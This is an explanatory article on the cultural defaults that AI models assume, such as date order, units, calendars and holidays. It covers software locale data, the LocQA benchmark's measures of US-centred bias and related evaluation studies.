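# Cultural defaults in AI systems: the calendars, units, holidays, names and norms that models assume

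## What a cultural default is

A cultural default is the convention an AI model uses when nothing in the conversation shows which one applies. Dates, units, currencies, public holidays, personal names and table manners differ from country to country, and users often don't say where they live. Unless the model asks, it answers using some country's conventions, and the user may not notice that it made an assumption.

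Suppose that on Wednesday, 2 December 2026, someone types in English: "Plan next week's dinners for my family on a budget of 150. Include one roast, and write a note inviting friends on the last day." Next week runs from 6 to 12 December if weeks start on Sunday and from 7 to 13 December if they start on Monday, so the friends could be invited for Saturday or Sunday. A shopping list headed 12/7 means 7 December to an American and 12 July to a Briton. An oven at 200 degrees is hot enough to roast a chicken in Celsius but too cool in Fahrenheit. The budget is plausible in dollars or euros but far too small in yen. Tuesday 8 December is a public holiday in Spain and Italy but a working day in the United States, and some families will be celebrating Hanukkah that week. The note also needs a time for dinner and perhaps some invented names for the guests.

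All of these choices depend on the *locale*, a place together with its language and conventions, such as Mexican Spanish or Swiss French. A question is *locale-ambiguous* if its right answer depends on a place it doesn't name. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research, presents a test made up of such questions. Its examples include "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?" Neighbours can ask each other these questions without ambiguity because they both know which country they mean.

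The language of a question narrows down which country the user might be in, but seldom to just one. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language of 29 countries, including Switzerland, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A resident of Geneva can therefore get a reply in flawless French that gives France's tax calendar. Such a reply is in the user's language but fails at *localization*, which means answering by the conventions and facts of the user's place.

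### What "Western" can mean

Critics often describe the defaults of AI models as Western, a word that runs together conventions of very different reach.

Some cultural defaults are specific to the United States and a few other places, such as oven temperatures in Fahrenheit, dates written month first, and Thanksgiving on the fourth Thursday of November. A model that assumes them misleads a reader in Munich as much as one in Mumbai. "Western bias" is a poor name for this, because most Western countries don't share these conventions.

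Other conventions are common to Europe, North America and Australasia without being universal. Offices close on 25 December, and a person's given name usually comes before the family name. A reply that assumed both would seem normal to an American or a Dane, but it might seem odd to a reader in Beijing, where the family name comes first and 25 December is a working day.

Some worldwide standards started in the West. Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582, and the metric system came out of revolutionary France, but most of the world now uses both. The Unicode Consortium's *Measurement systems*, a reference page for software translators, describes metric as the system of most countries and gives the United States and the United Kingdom their own entries. Those two systems also differ from each other: a US gallon holds about 3.79 litres and an imperial gallon about 4.55.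 A model that gives a Kenyan user distances in kilometres is following Kenyan practice, wherever the metre came from. One can still object to how such standards spread, but that is a different complaint from saying that the model mistook the user's country.

The distinction matters when interpreting test results. A recipe in grams and Celsius is, if anything, evidence against an American default. A Gregorian date may be wrong for a user in Kabul who uses the Persian calendar, but that error does not show an American default.

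### How ordinary software decides

Software had to settle these questions long before chatbots existed, and it does so with an explicit setting. When someone chooses a language and country while setting up a phone, the phone stores a short code such as en-GB, for English in the United Kingdom, and apps use it to look up the matching conventions. These generally come from CLDR, a collection of tables that the Unicode Consortium maintains along with its standard for characters and emoji. According to the consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026), all major software systems use the data, including every mobile phone. CLDR stood for Common Locale Data Repository until that release, on 22 October 2026, and now stands for Common Locale Data & Rules.

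The Unicode Consortium's technical specification, *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026), defines a locale more narrowly than AI researchers do, as only an identifier for a set of preferences that many people share. These preferences cover the formats of dates, times, numbers and currencies, units of measurement, alphabetical order, and the translated names of countries and languages. Much of the December request falls outside that list. The Unicode Consortium notes that a website may also want to remember a user's religion or whether the user eats kosher food, but leaves those preferences to the website.

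Software looks for defaults in different places depending on the convention. Date order is stored with the language data. If a phone set to Australian English (en-AU) finds no date pattern in the Australian file, it checks en-001, which covers English worldwide, and then plain English. The first day of the week, the calendar and the measurement system depend on the country instead, so the software ignores the language when it looks them up. For en-US, it checks US and then 001, the code for the whole world.

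| Convention | Where the software looks first | What the CLDR tables contain |
|---|---|---|
| Date order | Language, with national variants | Separate patterns for, say, American and British English |
| First weekday | Country | Monday for Australia and China, both of which had Sunday in earlier releases |
| Measurement system | Country | Metric, US or UK |
| Calendar | Country | Gregorian for the world, with additions for some countries |
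| 12- or 24-hour clock | Country | 24-hour since October 2026 for Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and Zambia |

A copy of the calendar table from IBM (2012) shows some of the additions. It lists the Gregorian calendar for region 001, Gregorian and then the Chinese calendar for China, and Gregorian, then Persian, then two forms of the Islamic calendar for Afghanistan. The copy illustrates the format but is too old to be a guide to current practice, because the consortium keeps revising the entries, as the changes to weekdays and clocks show. For units, the Unicode Consortium's *unit preferences* chart sorts defaults by quantity, use and size as well as by region, so the worldwide default is square kilometres for a large area and hectares for a smaller one.

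All this applies only when the code includes a country. Often it includes only a language, and the software fills in the rest from another table, of *likely subtags*. (A subtag is one piece of the code: the language, the script or the region.) The software looks up the most specific combination it has, then less specific ones, and stops at the first match. It then fills in only the missing subtags. For example, "zh", for Chinese, becomes zh-Hans-CN, which is Chinese in simplified characters, as in mainland China. The code zh-TW becomes zh-Hant-TW, with traditional characters, and the region stays Taiwan because the user had already specified it. The code "en" becomes en-US.

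So a conventional program given only "English" would also prepare the December plan for an American, with a week that starts on Sunday and quantities in US units. Conventional software can have a US default just as AI can, even if nobody involved thinks American habits are superior. The Unicode Consortium derives the likely-subtags table partly from population data, calls it heuristic, and warns that it may change.

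The resemblance to AI models is limited, however. The same table maps "ja", for Japanese, to Japan, whereas most of the models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested lean towards US answers even in other languages. The table is also public, so anyone can look up an entry and dispute it. Users can override it too. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML) Part 6* describes how software can read a region from the code, infer it from the likely-subtags table, or use a special "rg" key to replace it. With that key, someone in London can keep American English spelling and still get British regional conventions. TC39's *Intl Locale Info Proposal* (2026), a late-stage draft from the committee in charge of the JavaScript language, would make such settings easier for programmers to access by letting a web page read a locale's week data, hour cycle and measurement system directly.

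### What a language model has instead

A large language model has no such field. It takes text as input and produces more text, so information about the user's country can come only from that input. Without that information, the reply depends on patterns from training.

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers run an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it gets. Given "What is the emergency number?", a base model may continue with an answer or with four more questions, as if the line came from a school worksheet. Developers then train the model further on sample requests paired with good replies to produce an *instruction-tuned model*, which answers as an assistant. Much of the later training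 uses *preference data*, which records which of two replies to the same request a human rater or another model judged better.

People usually use the finished model through a product, and the company that runs the product can put a *system prompt* before the conversation. This text, which users normally don't see, may set the assistant's tone, give today's date, or include a line such as "The user is in Chile." That line works roughly like the code es-CL on a phone, except that the phone retrieves the same table entry every time, while the line only makes Chilean answers more likely.

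One model can therefore show different defaults in different products, depending on what each company tells it about the user. Researchers often leave out that information. In their main test, Mor-Lan and colleagues sent only the question, without instructions or examples, which is the right way to find out what the model itself assumes. A phone app that passes along the user's country may do better than their figures suggest.

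### Knowing a convention and using it

When a model gives the wrong local answer, it may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and still produce another country's answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe this as the difference between a model's capabilities and its propensities. Here, a model "knows" a convention only in the sense that it answers correctly when the question names the place, and "chooses" one only in the sense that it follows that convention when the question names no place. Neither word implies that the model deliberates.

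The paper's example is a model that may know the drinking age in Indonesia but gives the American one when asked in Indonesian. By the paper's data, both ages are 21, so the answer wouldn't show which country's law the model had used. A better example from the same work is a question in French about when the constitution was signed. One model replied that the United States Constitution was signed on 17 September 1787. Ignorance of French history is an unlikely explanation, since so much has been written about French constitutions, but only a second question that names France could rule it out.

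Older examples involving manners show the same gap. The Conversation reports that in 2023, when given a story about a couple who left a four per cent tip in a Madrid restaurant, ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, short of money or unhappy with the service. That is a sensible guess by the North American standard of 15 to 25 per cent, but people in Spain need not tip at all. The question was not locale-ambiguous, because the story named Madrid, yet the model applied another place's norm. By early 2024 ChatGPT mentioned the cultural difference when asked whether a tip was appropriate, though it is unclear whether this came from newer training data or a specific fix by OpenAI. Around the same time, however, it assumed that guests who arrived for dinner at 8:30 p.m. were late, although the story gave neither a country nor the time of the invitation. Those versions of ChatGPT are long out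 of date, and their behaviour is weak evidence about current models. The tipping example is still instructive because the web has many tipping guides, so a model trained on them could easily have learned the Spanish custom without applying it to the couple in Madrid.

To tell the two failures apart, one can ask in Korean for the international dialling code, first with "Locale: South Korea" in front and then without it. If the model gives +82 the first time and +1 the second, it has learned the fact and the error comes from its default. If it gives +1 both times, it more likely lacks the fact, though a very strong default could produce the same result. The test is clearer in Korean than in Spanish. A model that answers a Spanish question about the national currency with "the dollar" may be assuming the United States, but the dollar is also the currency of Ecuador and El Salvador.

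## Measuring what a model assumes

Most tests of a model's cultural knowledge name the country in the question, so they measure what the model knows about that country but not which country it would assume if none were named. Mor-Lan and colleagues liken the country's name in such a prompt to an oracle that resolves the ambiguity for the model.

Suppose two models both know the drinking age in every country. When a question names no country, the first always gives the American figure and the second goes by the language of the question. Both would score full marks on a test that names the country, but a user in Lyon who asks in French without mentioning France would get the wrong answer from the first.

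Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) point out in *MAPLE* that scoring answers for a single country can also mislead. A model that always names the US Census Bureau as the source of census figures would be right every time with American users. Their benchmark, LocalNewsQA, therefore includes 1,700 questions that each have different answers in two countries. The researchers give the model one country and then the other, and check whether its preference between the answers moves the right way both times. This measures whether a model responds to a place it has been told about, but a test of its default has to leave the place out.

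### How LocQA works

Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA, a test whose questions are written in a particular language but don't name a country. The researchers drafted about a dozen questions and hired 16 bilingual annotators, who helped extend the list to 44 and translated it into 12 languages. The subjects range from the retirement age and the first day of the working week to household plugs and the usual greeting on the phone. For each language, the annotators looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers, and a second annotator checked them.

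This produced 49 locales and 2,156 answers, or 44 for each locale. Each locale pairs a language with a country, so the United States appears under English and Spanish, Canada under English and French, and Switzerland under French and German. Spanish has 20 locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. "N/A" is a valid answer when a question doesn't apply to a country, such as a question about presidents for a country that has never had one.

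LocQA's translators had to keep every question ambiguous. In Hebrew they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which would have pointed to Israel. But an Israeli would normally write "Knesset". People's ordinary questions probably contain more cultural cues like this than LocQA's do, in which case the test overstates how often a model picks the wrong country in everyday use.

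A few questions also fit American history unusually well, such as when the declaration of independence was signed. France has no such document, so a model that gets this question in French might reasonably assume that the user means the American one.

### The two bias scores

Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate *global bias*, the pull towards US answers, separately for each language other than English:

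B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions on which the model's reply includes the US answer. P_exp is the share that coincidence would produce. It is the average, over the questions, of the fraction of the language's countries whose own answer matches the US one. The published score is the mean over the 11 languages, weighted equally so that Spanish doesn't dominate.

Without the subtraction, a model could look American for being right, for instance by giving Indonesia's drinking age, which is the same as the American one. Here is a small example with real conventions and invented replies, all to questions in Indonesian:

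| Question | US | Indonesia | Malaysia | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Currency | Dollar | Rupiah | Ringgit | Rupiah |
| Dialling code | +1 | +62 | +60 | +62 in Indonesia, +60 in Malaysia, +1 in the US |
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 999 | 911 |

Three of the four replies contain the US answer, so P_obs is 0.75. Both countries share the US answer only on the first question, so P_exp is 0.25 and the global bias is 0.5. A model that gave the Indonesian answer every time would still match the US on one question in four, but its bias would be zero. If Malaysia's drinking age were 18, only half of the countries would match on that question and P_exp would fall to 0.125.

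*Regional bias* compares the countries that share a language. For a country c:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

This time P_obs(c) is the country's share of all matches between the model's replies and the local answers, and P_exp(c) is its share of the matches in the answer key. A reply counts as one match for every country where it is valid. In the key, an answer that m countries share counts m times for each of them, because a model that chose a country at random would be m times as likely to give that answer. The model over-represents the country if the result is above 1 and under-represents it if the result is below 1.

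In the example, the key gives each country a count of 5, two for the shared drinking age and one for each of the other questions, so each has an expected share of 0.5. The replies match Indonesia three times and Malaysia twice, for shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Regional bias is 1.2 for Indonesia and 0.8 for Malaysia. The reply "911" matches neither country and affects only the global score. To get a single figure per model, the researchers average each country's distance from 1, which here gives 0.2.

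### What the 32 models answered

On average, the US answer appeared in 50 per cent of replies to non-English questions, compared with the 26 per cent expected from coincidence, so average global bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, a small open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and all three companies have since released successors.

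Mor-Lan and colleagues sort the replies that contain a US answer by how the model uses that answer. The largest group, 17.5 per cent of all replies, is *intrusion*, their term for replies that give the correct local answer and add the American one. One model, asked in Korean for the international dialling code, said it depended on location and listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan.

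*Selection*, at 8.7 per cent, means that the model chose an answer that is valid in some of the language's countries and also in the United States. In the example, a model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. This is weak evidence of an American default, because Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, and a model that favoured the country with the most speakers would give the same answer.

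In 6.5 per cent of replies, the US answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a question in French by dating "the constitution" to 1787. The researchers call this *erasure*. *Framing*, in which the model explains the local answer by comparison with the US, accounted for 1.4 per cent. They include here a Spanish reply about verb forms that added details for English "as a comparison". By subtraction, roughly another 16 per cent of replies contained the US answer only because it was also the local one.

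The bias varied a good deal by subject.

| Subject | US answer in replies | Expected by chance | Global bias | Average regional distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6% | 10.3% | 0.304 | 0.228 |
| Language | 68.8% | 45.5% | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2% | 31.1% | 0.071 | 0.687 |
| Law | 58.9% | 53.8% | 0.052 | 0.179 |

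Questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the national anthem, have the highest global bias. They also have the highest possible score, because their answers are seldom the same as the American ones. For law, the US answer is right more than half the time, so the score cannot exceed about 0.46. When each score is divided by its possible maximum, language comes first at 0.43, followed by holidays at 0.37 and state and country at 0.34. Law and leisure stay near 0.1 with or without this adjustment, though each has only a handful of questions. The law questions cover jaywalking, paid leave and pepper spray, so they are weak evidence about law in general.

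Regional distortion is greatest in the leisure and culture questions, which cover football World Cup wins, family size and retirement. When the models left out the US answer to these questions, they heavily favoured some of the countries that share a language and neglected others.

Across all subjects, the models' answers in Spanish over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Their answers in French over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their answers in English over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa and two rich Western countries, Australia and New Zealand.

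Much of this pattern follows population. The researchers plotted each country's regional bias against its number of speakers, including second-language speakers, and a logarithmic curve fitted best. On this curve, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher. The curve explains 41 per cent of the variation between countries, against 14 per cent for a straight line.

The curve leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so Mor-Lan and colleagues go too far in calling the models "demographic probability engines". The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers but is still under-represented. The amount of text each country has put online may matter as much as its population, though LocQA doesn't test that.

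### When the question does name the country

The researchers also ran the questions with the place stated first, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Accuracy falls when only the language hints at the place, and a later section covers this drop, called the explicit–implicit localization gap. Models still made some errors when the place was stated, and the more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its errors in which the US answer appeared. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70 per cent right.

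A stronger model can have a larger US share of errors while giving fewer American answers. If a weaker model makes 30 errors in 100 questions, three of them American, and a stronger one makes five, one of them American, the US share doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The correlation does suggest that as models improve, their American errors decline more slowly than their other errors. The scoring rule is slightly too broad, because it counts a US answer even if the model mentioned it only as a contrast. Some of the "American" errors may therefore be wrong local answers with a remark about the United States attached.

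### Whether a list should count

The largest part of the measured bias is intrusion, in which a reply gives both the right local answer and the American one. How to interpret the headline figure therefore depends on whether such replies are biased.

One argument for counting answers that add the United States is that someone who asks in Korean for a dialling code has little use for the American one. Mor-Lan and colleagues object less to lists than to the models' tendency to include the United States as the extra entry, which makes it the country against which all others are explained. A long list also makes the user search for the relevant line.

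However, the user still gets the right answer, and in the Korean example the country's name appears beside it. Many Korean speakers also live in the United States. The objection is stronger for Spanish, because LocQA itself treats the United States as a Spanish-speaking locale, so a complete list for Spanish speakers should include it.

The formula also handles lists badly. P_exp describes a model that gives a single country's answer, whereas P_obs counts the US answer anywhere in a reply, however long. If the model in the Indonesian example had listed the answers for every country in the world, it would have scored 0.75, the highest possible global bias, without favouring any country. A better measure would compare how often Korean replies mention the United States with how often they mention another foreign country, such as Japan. LocQA doesn't allow this, because its scoring checks only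 for the US answer and the answers of countries where people speak the language.

Judging roughly from the published averages, if the models had left out the American answer in every case of intrusion, that answer would have appeared in about 32.5 per cent of replies instead of 50, and global bias would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.24. The higher bias figure reflects how often the models bring the United States into a reply. The erasure rate of 6.5 per cent is closer to what most people would mean by a model mistaking the user's country, though one wrong answer in 15 is still a lot for such basic questions.

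### How reliable the scoring is

Simple text matching can mark "1 de enero" wrong when the expected answer is "January 1st". *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) tested this kind of scoring on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by rewriting correct answers with another valid spelling, date format or time format. DROP's official exact-match score fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 points, but even a 36-point drop is large. The paper also found that benchmarks have cultural defaults. In 11 widely used English benchmarks, American forms made up between 62 and 94 per cent of the spellings, dates, times and units that the researchers could classify. When spelling was excluded, American forms were still the majority in eight of the 11.

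LocQA instead uses an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge first works out which local answers mean the same as the American one. It then reads each reply and picks out the answers that the model presents as correct, ignoring any that the model mentions only to rule out. The researchers checked 80 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 97 per cent. They also repeated the scoring with GPT-5-mini, and the two judges' global bias scores correlated at 0.99. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but both could still be making the same mistake.

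AI judges can be poor at cultural questions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemini judge with a native speaker on 1,238 answers about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. The two agreed closely on language quality but hardly at all on whether the content was true, where the judge was much too lenient. LocQA's judge only has to match a reply against a short list of known answers, so LocQA's results are probably more reliable than that comparison suggests.

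A bigger problem is that in 18.2 per cent of cases the judge found neither a valid local answer nor the American one. The rate ranged from 11.3 per cent in English to 27.8 per cent in Hebrew, and from 5 to 51 per cent across models. Some of these replies may be sensible, such as those explaining that the answer depended on the country and giving no figures. Others were refusals or irrelevant. All of them lower a model's global bias, because a reply with no answer can't contain the American one. Models that gave concrete answers more often had markedly higher bias (a correlation of 0.80).

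Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore recalculated global bias using only the replies that contained an answer, and the new ranking of models correlated with the old at 0.81. The order stayed broadly the same, but individual models may well have moved several places. A score near zero, like Falcon 3's, doesn't by itself show that a model localizes well. Empty replies don't affect regional bias, because they add nothing to either side of the ratio.

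### Open answers and multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions would remove the need for a judge, since a program can check which letter the model chose, but they would also change what the test measures. Showing a model 911, 112 and 999 as options gives it the local answer and a strong hint that the question is about countries. The format also prevents the model from listing several answers or asking where the user lives, which are two of the most interesting responses to a locale-ambiguous question.

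Models can score far lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Uzor and colleagues put the same 59 questions about Igbo culture to models in both forms. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 per cent of its open answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2 and 26 per cent. Part of the gap reflects a harder task, because the open version required an explanation as well as a fact. The models are also old, and a single person marked the open answers.

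*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested whether 18 open models could name figures such as the supreme sky god in ten mythologies. With ten names to choose from, the models were right 67 per cent of the time on average, but they produced the name unaided only 26 per cent of the time. A model can therefore recognise a local answer that it would seldom produce itself. Every question named the culture, so the study measured knowledge and recall, not which mythology a model would assume.

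Guessing also affects how consistent a model appears. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), which examines whether models give the same answers in eight languages, puts the chance that two random replies agree at about 0.25 with four options and below 0.01 without options. When the options were removed, the consistency score of one model, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 0.58 to 0.24.

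For questions about values, researchers disagree about how multiple-choice options affect a model's answers. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found that models matched human cultures better when they could answer freely, and that reordering the choices changed their answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues cite that work as their reason for using open questions. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found that results on cultural values were unstable across formats. But the literature review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, also lists work by Moore and colleagues that found answers fairly consistent between the two formats. Answers about facts, such as the emergency number, are less likely to change with the format than answers about attitudes to authority. Even so, the rate of US answers on a multiple-choice test is not directly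 comparable with LocQA's 50 per cent.

### Adding the missing context

Adding a location to a prompt and checking whether the answer changes can also expose a default. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash and asked whether the patient should go to an emergency room or see a doctor by appointment. In English, the model chose the emergency room in 30 per cent of runs. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised this to 40 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, while Tokyo lowered it to 6.7 per cent and Mumbai to zero. Without a location, then, the model answered the English prompt much as it did for a patient in the United States. In Japanese, it never chose the emergency room until Wong added the US location, which raised the rate to 46.7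 per cent.

Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical habits. That fits the Japanese result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the language made a difference even when the country was fixed. When every version placed the patient in the United States, the rate was 40 per cent in English and 96.7 per cent in Chinese. The study covers one model and one set of symptoms, with 30 runs for each version.

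Both methods need a reply that a researcher can score as one convention or another. Many requests don't produce such a reply, including the December dinner plan in the previous section and a request for advice about a wedding. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) developed a method for these cases in *Contextualized Evaluations*, which is to write the missing information as follow-up questions with possible answers. For the request "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up is "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer is yes.

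The team took 3,580 requests from five datasets used to compare models and kept the 1,881 that three AI models all judged to need more context. The same models wrote follow-up questions for these requests. Human reviewers checked a sample of 154 requests and considered about three-quarters of the follow-up questions important. The researchers then compared replies in three settings: with the context given to neither the judges nor the answering models, to the judges only, or to both.

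Without the context, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 per cent to 40, with the rest tied, but when the judges and both models had the context, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53 per cent to 33. Judges also agreed with one another more often when they could see the context, by about 3 to 10 percentage points in most comparisons.

Malaviya and colleagues tested whom default answers suit by giving only the judge context about the user. GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 requests for each user characteristic, such as age, income or cultural background, with no information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant the same reply would be to different users, on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, it would rate the same wedding advice once for a Western user and again for users from other cultures. It rated the replies most relevant to Western users, people with middle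 to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

The method covers requests that LocQA can't, but it measures a model's assumptions less directly. A reply may suit Western users better without containing any American convention, and the ratings depend on what the judge believes other users want. Human raters checked 25 requests for each of three characteristics. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for cultural background and only 0.28 for income. The researchers call for stronger agreement before anyone treats the pattern as established. Both models date from 2024.

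## Dates and calendars

A hotel confirmation gives a check-in date of 03/04/2026. An American will probably turn up on March 4 and a Briton on 3 April, 30 days later. Both are real dates, so neither guest has reason to suspect a mistake.

Only some dates are ambiguous. In 25/04/2026 the 25 can't be a month, and 04/04/2026 means the same thing in either order. That leaves 11 dates in each month, or 132 days a year, for which the two orders give different valid dates. The international standard ISO 8601 removes the ambiguity by putting the year first, then the month, then the day, as in 2026-04-03. Writing out the month works just as well.

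English has no single date order, and people who build software and tests disagree on which one to treat as normal. Software given only the language, English, defaults to the United States and puts the month first. But *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) treats day-first as the English numeric format, as does *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026), which gives 3/7/1986 as the English form of 3 July 1986.

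### Which reading a model picks

Published tests reveal little about which date order models assume, because their designers usually keep the ambiguity from affecting the score. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) ask what date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. Their answer key accepts both 18 November 1997, counting back from 5 April, and 17 December 1997, counting back from 4 May. Bhatia and colleagues (2026) similarly tell their AI judge to accept any valid reading listed in the key. This is fair for testing arithmetic, but the scores don't show which order the model assumed.

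*DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 190 questions that used seven date formats, and four people graded the answers. Models did best when the month was written as a word, with 57 per cent correct for dates like "1616, April 23". They did worst, at 31 to 34 per cent, on dates that count days from the start of the year, such as 113/1616. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 63 per cent right.

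Those scores measure how well the models handled each format, but the test's examples show that they reveal little about defaults. The eight-digit strings 23041616 (day first) and 04231616 (month first) each have only one possible reading. Another example includes an ambiguous date, 01-05-2007, but the question is only whether John, born on 15-03-1985, was over 18 when he graduated that day. He was, whether the date is in May or January. The answer key also has at least one error. It gives day 273 of 2040 as 30 September, but 2040 is a leap year, so the correct date is 29 September. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

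LocQA, by Mor-Lan and colleagues, includes the question "What is the common format for dates?" But a model can correctly answer that French dates put the day first and still read a French user's 03/04 as 4 March rather than 3 April.

Models may well read dates month first in English, but the evidence is indirect. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found that models mostly wrote American English when the prompt didn't specify a variety. Asking for British English reduced this tendency but didn't always remove it. The study looked at spelling, vocabulary and phrasing, so applying its findings to dates is a guess.

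A simple, direct test would be to ask a model which day of the week 03/04/2026 falls on. "Wednesday" would mean the model had interpreted the date as 4 March, and "Friday" as 3 April. Asking again with the month spelled out would show whether the model can work out weekdays at all. Researchers could run both versions in several languages, with and without a stated country.

### Weeks, weekends and seasons

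Two of LocQA's questions ask which days make up the weekend and which day is the first workday. The American answers, Saturday and Sunday for the weekend and Monday for the first workday, are also correct in most of the world, so a model that assumes them hasn't shown a specifically American default. In Israel, an exception among LocQA's locales, the weekend is Friday and Saturday and the working week starts on Sunday. LocQA's global bias score counts a Hebrew reply that wrongly starts the working week on Monday as a US answer, although the reply matches the French and Chinese answers equally well.

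A similar problem affects the question of when middle-school pupils go back to school. The Spanish-speaking locales in LocQA lie on both sides of the equator, so pupils return around September in Spain but around March in Argentina and Chile, after the southern summer. A model that answers "September" in Spanish has assumed that the pupils live in the northern hemisphere, which includes the United States but also most of the world's population.

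LocQA's published score for holidays and the calendar combines these three questions with one on the number of public holidays and one on the start of the fiscal year. It therefore can't show how models handle seasons, and there is little direct evidence on that subject. A model could easily assume the wrong hemisphere's seasons, which would sometimes make its advice useless. Someone in Melbourne who asks what to plant in spring needs advice for September, not March.

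*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark that mostly tests arithmetic with time zones and clock changes. Its questions about the start of a week state the convention, for example that weeks begin on Sunday, so they test counting rather than which day a model assumes. The generated questions about business days use New York, London and Tokyo, which all have Saturday and Sunday off. On 500 realistic scenarios, GPT-5-nano gave exactly the right answer 73.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8 per cent. Both are small, cheap models, so these figures probably understate what the leading models can do.

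### Solar, lunar and lunisolar calendars

Everything so far concerns dates in the Gregorian calendar, which is *solar*: it adds leap days to keep the year in step with the seasons. The Persian calendar is solar too, but its year begins at the March equinox.

A *lunar* calendar follows the moon, whose cycle from one new moon to the next averages about 29.53 days. Twelve months therefore last about 354 days, 11 fewer than a solar year. The Islamic or Hijri calendar doesn't correct for the difference, so its months arrive about 11 days earlier each Gregorian year and take about 33 years to move through all the seasons.

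A *lunisolar* calendar also has lunar months but sometimes adds a thirteenth. Nineteen solar years contain almost exactly 235 lunar months, which is 19 × 12 plus seven, so seven extra months every 19 years keep the calendar close to the seasons. The Hebrew and traditional Chinese calendars work this way. The same day can therefore have six quite different dates:

| Calendar | Type | Date |
|---|---|---|
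| Gregorian | Solar | 3 April 2026 |
| Persian | Solar | 14 Farvardin 1405 |
| Shaka (Indian national calendar) | Solar | 13 Chaitra 1948 |
| Islamic (Saudi civil calendar) | Lunar | 15 Shawwal 1447 |
| Hebrew | Lunisolar | 16 Nisan 5786 |
| Chinese | Lunisolar | 16th day of the second month |

Many people use two of these calendars side by side. China and Saudi Arabia both use the Gregorian calendar for official purposes, but China uses the Chinese calendar for traditional festivals and Saudi Arabia uses the Islamic calendar for religious observances. A user in Riyadh or Shanghai therefore often wants a Gregorian date. *Gregorian bias*, a tendency to store, recall or compute dates better in the Gregorian calendar than in others, would be more worrying than a Gregorian default because it would also affect users who ask for another calendar by name.

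Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, suggest testing whether models understand the Islamic lunar calendar's drift through the seasons by asking what season Ramadan falls in during a given year. This question has its own cultural default, because it assumes a hemisphere. When Ramadan began in mid-February 2026, it was winter in Cairo and summer in Cape Town.

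### Japan's era years

Their own study is about *wareki*, the Japanese calendar that appears on official documents and driving licences. Today it uses the Gregorian months and days but numbers the years from the start of an era, and a new era begins when a new emperor takes the throne. The last four completed eras ended in Meiji 45, Taisho 15, Showa 64 and Heisei 31. The present era, Reiwa, began on 1 May 2019, so 2019 was Heisei 31 through April and Reiwa 1 from May.

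Suppose a ten-year contract began on 19 September of Heisei 27. Heisei 1 was 1989, so Heisei 27 was 27 + 1988 = 2015, and the contract ends in 2025. Reiwa 1 was 2019, so 2025 is 2025 − 2018 = Reiwa 7, and the end date is 19 September of Reiwa 7. Just adding ten to the era year gives Heisei 37, which doesn't exist because Reiwa replaced Heisei in 2019.

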